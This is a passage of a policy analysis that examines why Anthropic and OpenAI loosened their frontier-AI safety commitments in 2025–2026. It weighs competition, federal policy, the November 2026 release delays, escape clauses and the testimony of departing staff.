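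No American law required frontier developers to pause under Biden either. Anthropic's complaint that governments moved slowly applies to both administrations, and only its complaint that policy shifted towards competitiveness describes the retreat from regulation. That retreat may have made an existing problem look permanent. If so, it helps explain the new policy, but less than the phrase "anti-regulatory political climate" suggests on its own.

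This explanation must also pass a hoop test. If Anthropic needed rules to bind its rivals, it should have campaigned for them. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that it had done less than its own reasoning called for, though they recognised that the politics were difficult. Anthropic did more later in the year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted, which was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic's explanation passes the test, though the clearest evidence for it came months after the change it is meant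 to explain.

### What Anthropic's safety staff lost

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy and then came to see it more favourably. Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards for future models, but it did not lower any existing safeguard. It kept its third-level protections, which include automated filters meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost.

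They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could admit that it would not keep the promise and offer more transparency instead. They preferred the last option, but thought dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks.

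The old promise had been useful to safety staff even without a pause. Anthropic said it made safeguards a requirement for launch, which pushed the growing company to build better filters. An employee who needed engineers from another team could point out that the launch depended on their work. Under the new policy, that employee can point to a public goal and the embarrassment of missing it. Because Anthropic reports publicly on its progress, that may be enough when the goal is achievable, but it is less likely to be enough when meeting the goal would delay an important model by months.

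The difference began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. For a similar threshold, the old policy required, at a minimum, security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic also expected to need a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Without that security and written case, safety staff could have argued that the policy barred the company from proceeding, and executives would have had to restrict the model or invoke the escape clause. The new policy calls for records, monitoring, alignment tests and an externally reviewed report, and leaves the stricter security as a recommendation to the industry.

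Staff kept some other sources of influence. A designated officer still approves decisions on training and release, and employees can report violations anonymously. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to share the fully unredacted reports with all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. Fewer employees can now check whether the public version leaves out something important.

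### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed training its newest model so that it could strengthen security and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

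Anthropic delayed its next model in a month when OpenAI and Google had both released new ones. It had also held back Mythos for four months, by Amodei's account in Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*. These delays weaken the strict version of the competition argument, in which no single company can slow down without regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in connection with the February change that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested companies were constrained in this way.

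Even so, competition may prevent a company from promising an open-ended pause while leaving it room for a short one. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's highest security requirements could mean pausing development for years. A company could accept a six-week pause far more easily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the field must slow down enough to navigate safely.

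The delay also served Amodei's political aims. He announced it in the essay that proposed the new law, and said Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrated its belief in the proposal. A company that has already slowed down is more credible when it asks Congress to slow everyone. It also has more to gain, because a law would remove its disadvantage. The threat of regulation in late 2026 may therefore have encouraged the delay, though this does not make the safety reasons insincere.

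### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI had adopted its own exception for rivals ten months before Anthropic's new policy. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
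- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's last condition requires it to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, which Anthropic's old escape clause did not. Anthropic's clause did require it to ask the government for regulation, and OpenAI's has no such requirement. OpenAI's last condition gives safety staff a minimum standard to defend, but that standard depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, nearly any safeguard is enough. The main limit is then the condition on overall risk, and an executive could argue that one more dangerous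 model adds little to a danger that already exists.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this exception. OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are good enough. The four conditions for lowering OpenAI's requirements don't apply to these ordinary decisions.

OpenAI attributed the 2025 revision to four changes in its environment: stronger models that needed planned safeguards, more frequent launches, a growing number of frontier developers, and greater experience with safety work. It did not list federal policy, but that is only weak evidence against the federal retreat as a cause, since few companies would publicly say they had loosened a rule because federal pressure had eased.

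Another possible explanation is that OpenAI copied its escape clause from Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that two of its new safety reports paralleled those in Anthropic's policy, which already had a broader escape clause. If OpenAI copied the clause too, the two clauses are not independent evidence that competition was forcing companies to loosen their rules.

### What departing staff and witnesses blamed

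Former employees have less reason than current staff to protect a company's reputation, though many still hold its shares or work for a rival. In 2024, Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and others leaving OpenAI complained about its priorities, its leaders and its limits on publishing.

Two people who resigned in February 2026 raised different complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left about two weeks before the company announced its new policy. Sharma's public letter described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but did not attribute it to a particular rival, investor or government. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, Hitzig warned that advertising would give OpenAI a financial reason to exploit what users had told the chatbot. Hitzig's complaint is about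 commercial incentives, but it concerns privacy and manipulation more than tests for catastrophic risks.

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Rosie Campbell and other former insiders testified under oath. Their testimony is more reliable than an anonymous quotation because lying under oath is punishable, but they could only report what they were in a position to see. The lawyers also asked questions to establish whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so they had little reason to ask about federal AI policy. The accounts of the trial described earlier contain no conclusive evidence of regulation's influence, such as a message from an executive refusing a test because regulation had become less likely.

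The table records the causes that each source named.

| Source | Date of departure or statement | Causes named | Federal policy named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | Products ahead of safety | No |
| Kokotajlo | 2024 | Distrust of leaders; the board dispute | No |
| Brundage | October 2024 | Independence; limits on publishing | No |
| Campbell, under oath | Left in 2024, testified in 2026 | Shift towards products; changes on the board | No |
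| People who spoke to the Financial Times | April 2025 | Rivals; demand for new models | No |
| OpenAI's clause | April 2025 | Rivals without safeguards | No |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | No |
| Hitzig | February 2026 | Advertising | No |
| Anthropic's announcement | February 2026 | Ambiguous evidence; politics; requirements too hard to meet alone | Yes |
| Kaplan | February 2026 | Rivals | No |
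| Karnofsky | February 2026 | Flaws in the old policy; rivals who would not stop | As background |

Two of the 11 accounts mention federal policy, and only Anthropic's announcement gives it as a reason for the decision. Four explicitly mention rivals. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because the four people who left in 2024 were mostly describing events before Trump's election and could not have blamed the federal retreat that came after it. The last three rows also concern the same decision at the same company, so they should not count as three separate findings.

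Companies have good reasons to cite rivals or governments when they weaken a promise, because either explanation makes the change look like a response to circumstances. Saying "our investors wanted faster growth" would invite criticism and perhaps a lawsuit. None of the 11 accounts blames investors directly, but given these incentives, that is poor evidence that capital did not matter. Anthropic also wanted laws that would bind its competitors, and its explanation supported that campaign. But criticising federal policy carried some risk for the company, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration that same month, so its criticism is a little more credible than one that carried no risk.

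Former staff, by contrast, are good witnesses to whether their team lost influence, but much weaker ones to how far US government policy was responsible. A researcher who asks for more chips knows that the request failed, and can often say which manager refused it, but the reason may lie in a budget meeting or a conversation with investors that the researcher never heard about. Employees also tend to notice competition, because managers mention a rival's launch when they set a deadline. Managers are much less likely to explain that the company now expects fewer lawsuits or a weaker law.
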